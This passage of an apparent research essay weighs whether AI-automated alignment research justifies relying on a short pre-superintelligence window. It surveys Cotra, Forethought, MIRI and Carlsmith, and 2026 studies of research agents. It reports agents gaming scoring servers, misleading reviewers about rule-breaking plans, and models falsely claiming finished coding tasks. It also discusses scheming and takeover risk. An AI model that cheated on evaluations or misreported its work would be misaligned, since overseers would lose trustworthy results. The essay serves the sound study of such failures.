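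Nikola Jurkovic replied that the AI also has to take up the programme. If a company's leaders think agent foundations is a waste of time, their thousands of automated researchers will probably not work on it, and the notes people have prepared will have been useless. Jurkovic concluded that researchers should put more effort into making their programmes credible, and should postpone projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes the engineering easier. John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, thought the leaders' opinions would matter little, because outsiders could buy access to similar models and direct them as they liked. Others answered that companies might keep their best models for themselves, or have far more computing power than anyone else. If so, even a good research programme would need an influential supporter.

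The number of years matters much less for direction than for serial time. Someone can write down a clear problem in a month, and the first few are probably worth more than the hundredth. Extra years do help people identify mistaken programmes, and a programme that has survived ten years of criticism is safer to hand over than a six-month-old one. But a field that spent two years making its work easy for AI to continue might well leave a better starting point than one that spent ten years without thinking about it.

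### Preparations with long lead times

Some preparations take a long time however clever the people or AI systems making them are. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, discussed several in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that also runs a podcast. Her host, Rob Wiblin, summarises her view of the time available between automated AI research and uncontrollable superintelligence as perhaps a year or less. To decide what to do before then, Cotra asks what the AI systems of that period will be worst at compared with people today. They will understand the situation better than anyone does now, and will think and act faster. So she wants people to concentrate on things that inherently take a long time to set up:

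- *Physical infrastructure.* AI might design better protective equipment for a pandemic very quickly, but somebody still has to manufacture it. Cotra mentions the biological defences that one of her colleagues is working to build.
- *Social consensus.* An idea such as a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, and to spend computing power on safety in the meantime, takes years to become familiar. Until it is, officials may not think of asking AI to work out the details.
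- *Government use of AI.* Red tape makes it harder for governments than for companies to adopt AI. Cotra fears that the companies will have fast cars while their regulators have "horses and buggies".

More AI labour may not help with some tasks, such as negotiating a treaty. AI could find terms that suit both countries and ways to enforce them, perhaps in a day, but people from the two governments would probably still have to meet, argue and come to feel that the decision was their own. Cotra applies similar reasoning to deep theoretical problems. When one of a hundred AI systems working in parallel finds the first insight, all of them can start looking for the next, but they still have to go through three or four steps in order.

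Not everything on such a list takes years. At Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant proposal usually started with a fairly junior employee and went through two to four layers of approval. Cotra doubts that this process would suit a decision to spend a billion dollars on AI labour. A funder could agree on a faster procedure in a few months. It could also buy chips, or shares in chipmakers, so that it could still afford AI labour if prices rose sharply. These are routine tasks that an organisation can do on almost any timeline if it remembers to.

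*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, goes further than Cotra. It contends that progress depends on building institutional capacity and that structural barriers hold back automated alignment research more than any lack of intelligence does. If that is right, a company can have brilliant automated researchers and still make poor use of them. The paper therefore disputes the belief that alignment research will speed up as AI becomes more capable, so that most of the work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* is more confident about the technical work. It suggests that AI might soon outdo people at technical research, but that countries and companies trying to slow down would still depend on precedents and agreements made beforehand.

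All this shows that someone has to start early, but not that the world would be better prepared if AGI came later. Governments that ignore AI until it frightens them could waste ten years as easily as two. Still, only a longer timeline leaves time to build a factory that takes four years. The extra time seems likely to help social consensus in particular, since people get used to ideas without anyone planning it.

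The effect of time on money and people is easier to quantify. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, compares worlds in which AI research and development becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Forethought notes that the effective altruism community, which has funded and staffed much of AI safety, has historically grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. At those rates, its resources would grow 2.1 to 6 times larger in the eight years from 2027 to 2035, and 5.6 to 56 times larger in the 18 years from 2027 to 2045. Investments earn returns, and researchers train other researchers, who can build on what the field has already learned.

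The example of 1,000 alignment researchers left this out by keeping their number fixed. If the number grew by 25 percent a year, they would contribute about 3,800 researcher-years in three years and 33,300 in ten. With a favourable 250,000 researcher-years from AI, the later world would still have only about 12 percent more research in total. Growth alone therefore doesn't overturn the counterargument if people can only add to the AI's work. It matters more if the extra people improve that work, or if the extra money buys more of it. Forethought expects AI labour to be a particularly good use of a large fortune, because a funder could hire as many equally skilled AI workers as it could pay for, without recruiting or training anyone.

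Growth of this kind needs many years, because even the higher rate adds only 56 percent over two years. The growth could also stop. Forethought acknowledges that the movement might fizzle out, lose its money or drift away from its values, and a community that grew quickly when it was small may not keep growing that fast for another two decades.

More time should also improve what Forethought calls strategic understanding, which includes knowing what the dangers are. Researchers began publicly analysing some dangers in depth, such as a small group using AI to seize power, only in the last few years. If others remain undiscovered, AI labour may go to the wrong problem, however well each copy performs. Waiting until 2035 or 2045 would add 8 to 18 years of progress in fields from mathematics to philosophy, perhaps with help from AI at about today's level. More time doesn't guarantee better understanding,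 though, and a good year's work on a neglected danger could add more to it than a decade in which nobody looks for one.

Forethought also lists some disadvantages of waiting. The safety community has close ties to the leading AI companies, and may lose them if governments take control or China takes the lead. A later AGI might also come from a design that lacks language models' grasp of human values. Forethought still thinks the overall risk of AI takeover is quite likely lower on longer timelines, partly because it expects takeoff to be slower. But it advises experienced people who can start work on preventing takeover immediately to focus on short timelines, because it thinks there is more risk for them to reduce there and fewer other people will have had time to help.

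## The case that humans must solve alignment first

The arguments for preparation still leave most alignment research to AI. A more pessimistic view is that AI can't do the decisive part, either because any system able to do it is already dangerous or because nobody can trust its results until people have solved alignment. If so, there is no usable window, and AI contributes nothing in the worked example however many copies a company runs. Human researchers then have to solve alignment before anyone builds AI capable enough to help.

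### The ordering error

*The Compendium* (Leahy, Alfour and colleagues, 2024) argues that humanity must stop the race to AGI in order to survive. Carlsmith quotes its objection that plans to align AI in stages, such as OpenAI's, have an "ordering error", because people need to achieve alignment before they can use AI safely and effectively.

Suppose a company asks its AI for a way to align a more capable successor, and the AI produces a new training method and a long argument that it works. The company can take the AI's word for it only if it has already aligned that AI. Otherwise, its own researchers must check the argument, and the research can go no faster than people can follow. If the AI is far ahead of them, they might need years to check a single breakthrough, and a six-month window would close before they had confirmed anything. AI systems with aims of their own might also sabotage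 the work.

The comparison with preschoolers fits a superintelligence better than the roughly human-level researcher OpenAI had in mind, whose reviewers would be more like colleagues. Colleagues miss errors too, perhaps especially in alignment, but they don't usually need years to read one result. The charge is therefore much stronger if useful AI will be far more capable than the people checking it.

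*OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, a commentary on OpenAI's 2023 plan, gives a reason to think humans might have to solve alignment first. AI has different strengths from people, so it isn't clear that a "human-level" system can exist. By the time AI catches up with human researchers at its weakest research skill, it may be far ahead of them at programming or absorbing the literature. According to the commentary, the target is narrow at best: a company could miss it by building an AI too weak to be useful or, perhaps without noticing, one too capable for it to align.

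### Too hard for a safe AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, and leads it with Nate Soares, who distinguished serial from parallel research. According to a summary quoted by Carlsmith, they believed as of early 2024 that humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability, and should instead find ways to make people smarter and let those people work it out.

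In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI able to solve alignment would have to be smart enough to be dangerous, because the best human researchers are having great trouble with the problem. They say a merely human-level AI would fail as people do, and an honest one would tell its developers that it couldn't solve alignment.

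Chess programs far outdo people at one thing without being dangerous, but according to If Anyone Builds It, nobody can train an AI to be brilliant at alignment and harmless at everything else. A developer can train a chess program because every game has a result, and can train an AI to prove theorems because software can check each proof. Alignment, according to the book, has no comparable source of correct answers.

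This argument assumes that alignment needs a better mind than any human's, not just a lot of competent work. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book, disputes that assumption and proposes starting with AI that people can trust with research tasks that take about a year. That AI would then begin a chain of successors, each aligning the next, like the one in OpenAI's plan.

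Alignment may be lost at each step in such a chain. If it has a 98 percent chance of surviving each step, it has about an 82 percent chance of surviving ten and slightly less than an even chance of surviving 35. The chance per step might rise as AI gets better at alignment research, or fall because each generation can bring a new kind of problem. For example, a method that stops one model from inventing facts may do little to stop the next from flattering its users. People also still have to align the first system in the chain, which takes more than showing that it is too weak to do much harm.

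*The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 statement of its case, adds that many alignment problems don't appear while AI is too weak to be dangerous, so people would have to solve them on the first try that matters. In the discussion of the statement, one defender compared AI to a dragon being raised in a city. Whether the dragon grows up in a day or a decade, its owner has to predict how a large dragon will behave by watching a small one. The defender imagined that two dozen things change as AI becomes able to take over. If people see early signs of 12 and foresee another 6, they are still unprepared for the remaining 6.

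If this is right, even a long window may not help much. But another participant replied that a change of circumstances doesn't show that a method will fail, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Whether the method fails depends on which circumstances change. In the worst case, a weak AI already opposes its developers and behaves well only because it couldn't yet win, so its good behaviour is almost no evidence about how a strong one would behave. If AI isn't like that, experience with weaker systems could be a fairly good guide. One critic of the statement thought that three years with near-human AI would make takeover look about three times less likely.

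### Whether safety research can feed on itself

Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, AI speeds up the building of more capable AI. In the other, AI helps people make AI safe, which lets them put more capable systems to work on safety. Someone at MIRI who had worked on *The Problem*, but who called their own views an outlier there, denied that safety has a feedback loop in anything like the same sense. They saw no reason to expect AI to help safety research as much as capability research, or to think there was less safety work to do. In this person's view, advances in capability would therefore tend to widen the gap between capability and safety, and a halt was by far the most plausible way to close it.

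The capability and safety loops differ because successful capability research produces a better AI researcher, while successful safety research lets the company use one safely but doesn't build it. Carlsmith acknowledges that if people stop advancing capabilities, the safety loop also stalls, because it can't draw on more capable AI.

Research could continue while the loop is stalled, though, because a company that stopped improving its AI could keep thousands of copies of the existing system working on alignment. The objection gives a good reason to expect safety research to fall behind if capability research continues at full speed. That supports slowing down once AI becomes useful, but it doesn't show that AI will be useless for alignment until it is dangerous.

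### A halt instead of a later date

If human research time is the only input, the later world in the worked example has 3.3 times as much research as the earlier one. The extra research lowers the risk only if 10,000 researcher-years might be enough to solve alignment when 3,000 aren't, even though this looks like the usual argument at its strongest.

MIRI's leaders think the shortfall is far larger. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* quotes Yudkowsky's guess that alignment researchers of ordinary ability, given a hundred years, would settle on "a plausible-sounding non-solution" and kill everyone at the end. If he is right, moving AGI from 2027 to 2030 adds three years of research that would have failed anyway. Yudkowsky can therefore agree with the people who rely on the window that a few years of human research matter little, although he thinks this because he expects the research to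 fail, and they think it because they expect AI to do so much more of the work than humans.

This is why MIRI wants a halt to last until a condition is met, rather than until a set date. *The Problem* recommends not building superintelligence, at least until there is a scientific consensus that people can do so without destroying themselves. MIRI also calls for a rapid policy response, because governments can't impose a halt after somebody has built superintelligence.

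Yudkowsky thinks a halt alone would mostly give the same researchers more time to fail. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt (2025) sees human intelligence amplification as a way out, perhaps the main one, if something has delayed AGI for a while, even precariously. The hope is that much smarter people would solve alignment. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, also from If Anyone Builds It, suggests that researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein might recognise their own blind spots and develop a theory that works on the first try, or might at least write better treaties if they couldn't.

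Enhanced people might have an advantage over AI because, as Carlsmith points out, they might have human-like values by default, whereas a developer has to learn how to give such values to an AI. Possible methods of enhancement include gene editing, connecting brains to computers, and whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a person's brain on a computer.

tsvibt defends the idea with a reversal test. Making people less intelligent presumably wouldn't lower existential risk, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the best one. Raising it would therefore probably lower the risk. But smarter people could also build dangerous AI sooner, so the benefit depends heavily on the halt holding while they work.

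A halt would probably have to last a long time. If human enhancement meant altering embryos, the first enhanced researchers would need about 20 years to grow up. Methods for enhancing adults could be quicker, if anyone can make them work. Three extra years before AGI would therefore add little as research time, but they could matter a great deal if governments used them to agree on a 30-year halt.

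### Carlsmith's replies

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith writes that he used to ask how hard it would be for people alone to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence. He now thinks this was the wrong question, and that people should first aim for AI that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Following Jan Leike, he calls this an "alignment MVP", after "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use.

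He argues that building an alignment MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. People who could never align a superintelligence directly might still manage to align a system of roughly their own ability, and then use its help to align a superintelligence.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks people can solve the whole problem and should do so before using AI. It works less well against Yudkowsky and Soares, who don't think people can solve it at their present ability. Against them, Carlsmith must also claim that an alignment MVP is much easier to build than an aligned superintelligence. He believes this but accepts that it is disputable.

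He also expects AI to become useful before it becomes dangerous. He argues that an AI capable of taking over would probably also be capable of expert alignment research, partly because it would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself. So somebody would probably have AI good enough to do the research for at least some time before a takeover.

If every AI that can take over can also do alignment research, the ability to do the research can't arrive later than the ability to take over. But the two could arrive together, leaving no window in which AI can do the research but can't yet take over. Carlsmith acknowledges in *AI for AI safety* that the ability to take over might also come first, and the AI could then leave its own alignment problem for later. His argument makes a window plausible but gives little indication of how long it would last.

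His point about weaker systems is more persuasive, because it doesn't require any one AI to solve alignment. AI already helps researchers label the parts of a model and monitor models' reasoning for signs of cheating. Somewhat better AI could run many experiments to find out which ways of checking AI's work are reliable. People could then use those methods to check the work of the next system, which might take on more theoretical questions.

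If alignment comes in degrees like this, much of the ordering error disappears. A company only has to trust an AI enough for its current task, and running a specified experiment requires far less trust than designing a successor. Carlsmith adds that people needn't hand everything over even to an alignment MVP, since they could keep supervising it. Leahy and colleagues could still reply that the last and hardest tasks require nearly complete trust, and that success at the easy ones doesn't guarantee that an AI will deserve it.

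A reader of Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* raised a more practical difficulty. A company that did everything right may be able to safely use much more capable AI than it can given how large companies actually behave. Each company has its own limit, so the window might exist only for careful developers, but humanity's survival depends on every company.

Carlsmith accepts that the pessimists could be right that no amount of work by people and human-level AI would be enough. Humanity would then have to refrain from building superintelligence or turn to enhanced human researchers. He supports careful work on enhancement, but worries that it would take more restraint than the world can manage if timelines are short and takeoff is fairly fast. Even then, he thinks AI could help show that the problem is that hard, and might speed up the science of human enhancement.

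## Whether AI can do the alignment research that matters

Carlsmith and his critics were mostly arguing about AI researchers that didn't exist yet. In two 2026 studies, researchers working with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, left AI agents to work on alignment problems for days, and both times the agents got better results than people had. But a computer could score every attempt in both studies, and the sceptics' doubts are mainly about research that nobody knows how to score.

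### A weak teacher and a strong student

OpenAI set out to solve the problem that people can't reliably judge AI much smarter than they are. Researchers can imitate this problem by having a weak model train a strong one, with the weak model standing in for people and the strong model for the smarter AI. Because the researchers know the right answers, they can measure how much the weak model's poor teaching harmed the strong model's performance.

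Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

*performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's best possible score − teacher's score)*

The best possible score is what the strong model gets after training on correct answers. Suppose that score is 80 percent and the weak teacher gets 60 percent. If the strong model gets 65 percent after training on the teacher's answers, it has recovered 0.25 of the 20-point gap. A value of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and a value of 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct answers.

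*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) used this measure to compare people with AI. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed ideas, trained models and shared their findings on a forum, and after five more days they had recovered 0.97. Their 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

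The comparison somewhat favoured the agents. They started with the researchers' versions of the earlier methods and had 800 hours, several times what two people work in a week. They could also submit unlimited answers to the server that scored them, so they were practising on the test. Still, their best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on a maths task they had not practised on, which suggests that it was more than a trick for one test. A company could also buy another 800 hours of agent work whenever it wanted.

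People gave each agent a different vague suggestion to start from, such as to look inside the model or to give some training examples more weight. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these suggestions soon settled on similar ideas and recovered a little less than three times as much of the gap as the two researchers had. But the agents did worse when the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing than when the agents could choose to try a small experiment first.

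The agents also tried to cheat. On the maths task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it had the strong model pick that answer and ignored the teacher. On a task about judging code, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Others extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of this, and when they closed these loopholes, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours.

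The researchers caught these tricks and disqualified the entries. They could do so because they knew an honest solution had to use the teacher's answers and the strong model's own knowledge. In a less well-defined project, it may be hard to tell whether an agent has found a clever shortcut or avoided the problem.

The results also transferred unevenly. The best method recovered only 0.47 of the gap on the coding task, though that was still about double the best result from human-tuned methods. The second-best method recovered 0.75 on maths but reduced performance on code. One of the agents' methods had recovered 0.78 of the gap on the chat task. When Wen and colleagues then tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's real training systems, the model's score rose by half a point, which could easily have been chance.

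The researchers suspect that they drew out the model's own opinions too crudely, and they tested only one idea, so the failure doesn't show that such methods can't work on large models. But the two models in the main experiment were tiny by current standards, and a method that works only on models that small would do nothing to prevent a takeover. Anthropic said the study did not show that its models were general-purpose alignment scientists, because the company had deliberately chosen a problem unusually well suited to automation.

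### Ten failures that people could already measure

In August 2026, a second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, covered ten problems rather than one. They included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. They then trained a small model for about half an hour, checked its score and tried again, repeating this for up to 48 hours.

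The researchers had made this test harder to game. A method scored zero unless it improved all of its three to five benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, and kept one benchmark hidden until the end.

On the hidden benchmark, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on all ten failures. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. The trained models behaved better in almost every comparison using Petri, a tool in which one AI invents situations to provoke bad behaviour in another. Together, these results are considerably stronger evidence than there was in April that the agents had changed how the models behave.

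*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), a fuller account of the study, compares the agents with 28 recruits who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. On each of the seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours.

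The researchers do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the 28 people could only write a proposal and couldn't test it or fix it. The agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 that were run and scored, and when scores are noisy, the top score is partly luck. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's other abilities intact. A single trial run might have shown some of the 28 what was wrong. People at leading companies might also have had better ideas, or more reason to work hard on them.

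The result shows that an agent costing about $4 an hour, not counting the computing power for training, can try so many ideas that the quality of each one matters less. It doesn't show that Opus 4.8 has better ideas than an alignment researcher. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the tests, AI searches for methods that pass them, and people refine what it finds.

Human ideas didn't help as starting points either. Chen and colleagues gave 30 groups of agents a human idea to develop and let another 30 choose their own, and the two sets did about equally well. This counts against Nesov's hope that AI will get more done if people leave it a research programme to continue, but only for this kind of problem. All the agents had read the human-written literature, and people had already chosen the failures and found ways to measure them. Africa expected that part of the work to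 need human judgement for longest.

The choice of score turned out to matter a great deal. In one test, agents had only one benchmark for prompt injection, a failure in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document it is reading. Their best method closed 71 percent of the distance to a perfect score on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2 percent and minus 12 percent, meaning the second score got worse. An agent that is very good at improving a score will therefore quickly produce a lot of work of little value if people have chosen the wrong score.

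The models' scores for following instructions fell with all ten winning methods, and by between 9.5 and 12 points with five of them. Even in the careful version, the researchers' check let these methods through because it had too few test questions to reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

Cheating was rarer than one might have feared after April. The researchers flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly because an agent had resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score. Eight times, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the low figure may not hold for agents that are.

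One smaller experiment resembles the first link in OpenAI's planned chain of successors. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training examples. The best set, with only 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65 percent on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released. That is impressive for such a short time, but the audit covered only failures that people had already identified, and the difference in ability between the two models was small.

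### Research that people judge badly

The two studies leave out the decision that all this research is meant to inform. Before a company releases a more capable model, somebody has to assess how likely the model is to be scheming, meaning secretly pursuing an aim of its own. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, argues that AI could help produce a convincing assessment that is badly wrong. Unlike those who think there is no usable window, Bowkis and colleagues are willing to suppose that the AI doing the research isn't trying to sabotage anything.

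They begin with hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Recognising a bus in a photograph has no clear written criteria either, but people are good at it. People are much worse at judging what a chatbot's performance on an honesty test implies about how the same model would behave if it ran a laboratory for a month. A company can't find out by giving a powerful model a real opportunity to do serious harm, so it has to judge how much to rely on indirect evidence, such as behaviour in staged situations or signals from inside the model.

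If people judge alignment research badly, training an AI on their judgements reduces the errors they notice but not the ones they miss. Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 90. After training on the reviewers' ratings, the agent makes only 10 of the noticeable errors, but still makes the 10 that nobody penalised. A company that counts the errors its reviewers find will think the agent's work is nine times as reliable, even though the reviewers miss just as many errors as before. They may miss more if unnoticed errors make reports more persuasive, since training then rewards those errors.

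Developers already see crude versions of this. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of coding tasks that it could not complete honestly, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task 29 percent of the time. People caught this because code is fairly easy to check. They may not notice if an agent overstates what an experiment implies about a future model.

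AI may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that. Reviewers can look for this problem once they know about it, but an agent might also reveal the test through clues too subtle for them to notice.

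Mistakes become more serious when a company combines many results. Suppose a company initially gives a new model an even chance of scheming, then gets reassuring results from ten studies, each result twice as likely if the model is honest as if it is scheming. If the studies are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. If they all depend on the same assumption and together provide only as much evidence as one study, it falls only to 33 percent. A company that wrongly treats the studies as independent would then underestimate the chance of scheming by a factor of more than 300, even if each study is sound.

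Copies of one AI probably share more assumptions than human researchers do, and they can write more papers than anyone can read. Asking an AI to pick out the important papers doesn't solve the problem, because people then have to trust its judgement.

In most sciences, such mistakes eventually come to light. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. But if a company wrongly concludes that a system able to take over is safe, it may learn of its mistake only when the system takes over. Bowkis and colleagues therefore think that AI has to get these judgements right the first time.

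The same problems do much less harm in capability research. If an agent proposes a way to make a model better at programming, the company can train the model and see whether it writes better programs. If the proposal fails, the company loses some computing power and perhaps a few weeks, and it can use the result to decide what to try next. This supports the claim by someone at MIRI that AI will not help safety research as much as capability research. An agent equally skilled at both could still speed up capability research more, because people can use its results there without first settling a question they are bad at judging.

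The argument is mostly theoretical. Nobody has yet shown that AI-written alignment research misleads expert reviewers more often than human research does. The point about feedback also applies less during the window itself. By definition, AI can't take over during the window, so a company can repeatedly release a model, discover that it behaves badly and correct the method that had passed it as safe. The company has no second chance when it judges whether the first system that could take over is safe. The earlier practice will help with that judgment unless, as MIRI fears, that system differs from the earlier ones in some way that matters.

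Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways of training AI to do better. In the first, developers train it on related tasks that people can check, and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an AI might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and so become better at designing new ones. But people need to know whether the skill has carried over, which is hard if they can't judge the new tests. Anthropic has a similar hope for its April results. If the agents had found a way for strong models to learn well from weak teachers in any subject, developers could use it to train AI on research tasks that people judge badly.

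The second approach, scalable oversight, gives people better ways to judge. They might divide a difficult question into easier ones, or have two AI systems debate it so that a person only needs to settle the point on which the answer depends. But some of the smaller questions will still need judgement. Existing methods also assume that the answers are straightforward to combine, which they aren't if their uncertainties are correlated, as in the example of the ten studies.

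Researchers can test both approaches before they have to rely on them. They can have non-experts supervise an AI on tasks that experts judge well and non-experts judge badly, then ask the experts whether the supervision worked. They can have one group hide errors in papers and see whether another group finds them with AI help. They can also give an AI the early notes from research projects that ended after its training cutoff, since people know how those projects turned out.

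### Choosing experiments and understanding the results

Much of research lies between raising a given score and deciding whether a model is safe. A researcher has to choose the next experiment, notice when a result is due to chance, and know when to give up on an idea. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI does this. An AI or a human expert described each experiment and a fixed coding agent carried it out, so that the choice of experiments could be judged separately from the programming. The AIs and the experts worked on the same eight machine-learning problems and had 40 hours on a single chip. One kind of problem, making models resist adversarial prompts, belongs to alignment.

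Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, was an estimated 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt, measured by the experiment time needed to reach the same result. The estimate is based on only eight problems, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 4.4. Human attempts cost about $9,100 each on average, and the model's cost about $280 each. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled roughly every three months.

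This advantage matters when research steps have to follow one another. If half a year has time for only eight long training runs in a row, an AI that learned 2.3 times as much from each could get as far as an expert would in about 18 runs. Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments took hours, so it is unknown whether the advantage holds for experiments that take weeks.

The quality of the models' final results has improved more slowly. Compared with the experts' results, regardless of the time taken, the doubling time is 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. AI is rapidly getting better at reaching a good answer quickly, but is improving more slowly at finding a better answer than people would. This matters for alignment because an inadequate method isn't much use, however quickly AI finds it.

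Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Most used a standard recipe or combined published techniques, some modified a technique, and none contained a new one. This is limited evidence that the models can't invent techniques, because the human experts' submissions contained no new ones either and modified an existing one only 8 percent of the time. Forty hours on one chip may be too little to invent a technique, or these problems may not have required a new one.

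In a more telling experiment, on four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn told the models what to achieve but not how their work would be scored, and withheld the data they could have tested it on. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times that of the experts to 0.54 times. The experts had worked with the score, so 0.54 understates how the model would compare with people who also lacked it, and with only four problems the drop might be due to chance. But most alignment research has no agreed score, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how efficiently the model would do it.

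The models were also worse than the best experts at recognising when a result was due to luck. An expert would first measure how much results varied between identical runs, and then ignore any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. That is a problem when other people have to trust its results, although developers can probably train it to do otherwise.

Epoch AI has tried AI on its own work, which includes planning research projects, running pilot experiments and designing charts. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October 2026 round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 percent of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees. The models would have to meet all the requirements for a task before Epoch could hand it over. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that depends on judgement.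 They could suggest promising research directions, for example, but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

One of the failures is very close to what Bowkis and colleagues fear. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to respond, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. The conclusion sounded scientific, and Epoch's staff had to examine the experiment's setup to see that it was wrong.

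In November, Epoch tested six models, including newer versions of both leading models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that none met Epoch's employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stay with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. If this preference is common, a company can't make up for a shortage of human reviewers by having copies of the same AI review one another.

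AI that fails Epoch's standard can still be useful, because an employee can correct a draft that meets four-fifths of the requirements much faster than they could write one. Epoch already has AI make simple charts, which is part of one of its tasks. But an employee still has to find the requirements each draft misses, and when thousands of agents are producing drafts, there may not be enough employees to check them all.

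Epoch also tested whether AI can make a discovery from beginning to end. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to find a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the agents had never seen. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempt achieved 15 percent of the paper's improvement. These results are early and cover a single technique, but they make it hard to believe that AI in October 2026 could already replace a good researcher. They also fit the other evidence that AI is better at improving a method than at finding a new one.

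### What a month in the window is then worth

AI can already read the literature on a known alignment failure, propose training methods, test them and find one that works, if people supply a good test. It can also choose experiments more efficiently than experts when it can see a score. Nobody has yet shown that it can discover an unknown failure, build a reliable test for it, or judge whether a model that passes every test is safe.

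In the worked example, all these kinds of work were interchangeable. Suppose instead that alignment research needs both work that AI can do and judgement that people still have to supply, and that neither is useful without the other. If judgement now takes a third of researchers' time, AI that did everything else would let them spend all their time on it, and research would go three times as fast. Running more copies of the AI would not speed it up further, because they would be waiting for people.

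A month in the window is then worth three months before it, not 500 as in the favourable case. The table repeats the earlier comparison on this basis, with the same 1,000 researchers and a half-year window. It measures progress in years of work by people working without AI.

| Share of research time that needs human judgement | Months before the window that equal one month in it | Progress during the window | Total, window opens after 3 years | Total, window opens after 10 years | Later total ÷ earlier total |
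|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percent | 500 | 250 years | 253 years | 260 years | 1.03 |
| 1 percent | 100 | 50 years | 53 years | 60 years | 1.13 |
| 10 percent | 10 | 5 years | 8 years | 15 years | 1.88 |
| One third | 3 | 1.5 years | 4.5 years | 11.5 years | 2.56 |
| One half | 2 | 1 year | 4 years | 11 years | 2.75 |

A month in the window is worth more than a month before it in every row, so the modest claim holds. The bold claim is much weaker, because the half-year window adds more than seven extra years of human research only if judgement takes up less than about 7 percent of researchers' time. Nobody has measured the real share, but designing tests and interpreting results surely take up more than that today. For the bold claim to hold, the share would have to fall a long way before or during the window, and AI is improving fast enough that it might.

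The table also leaves out the possibility that bad research does harm, which it could if Bowkis and colleagues are right. A company with no evidence that its new model is safe might postpone the release, while a company with 500 reassuring papers that share one mistake might go ahead. Time in the window would then have made a catastrophe more likely, and extra copies of the AI would only have produced more papers with the same mistake.

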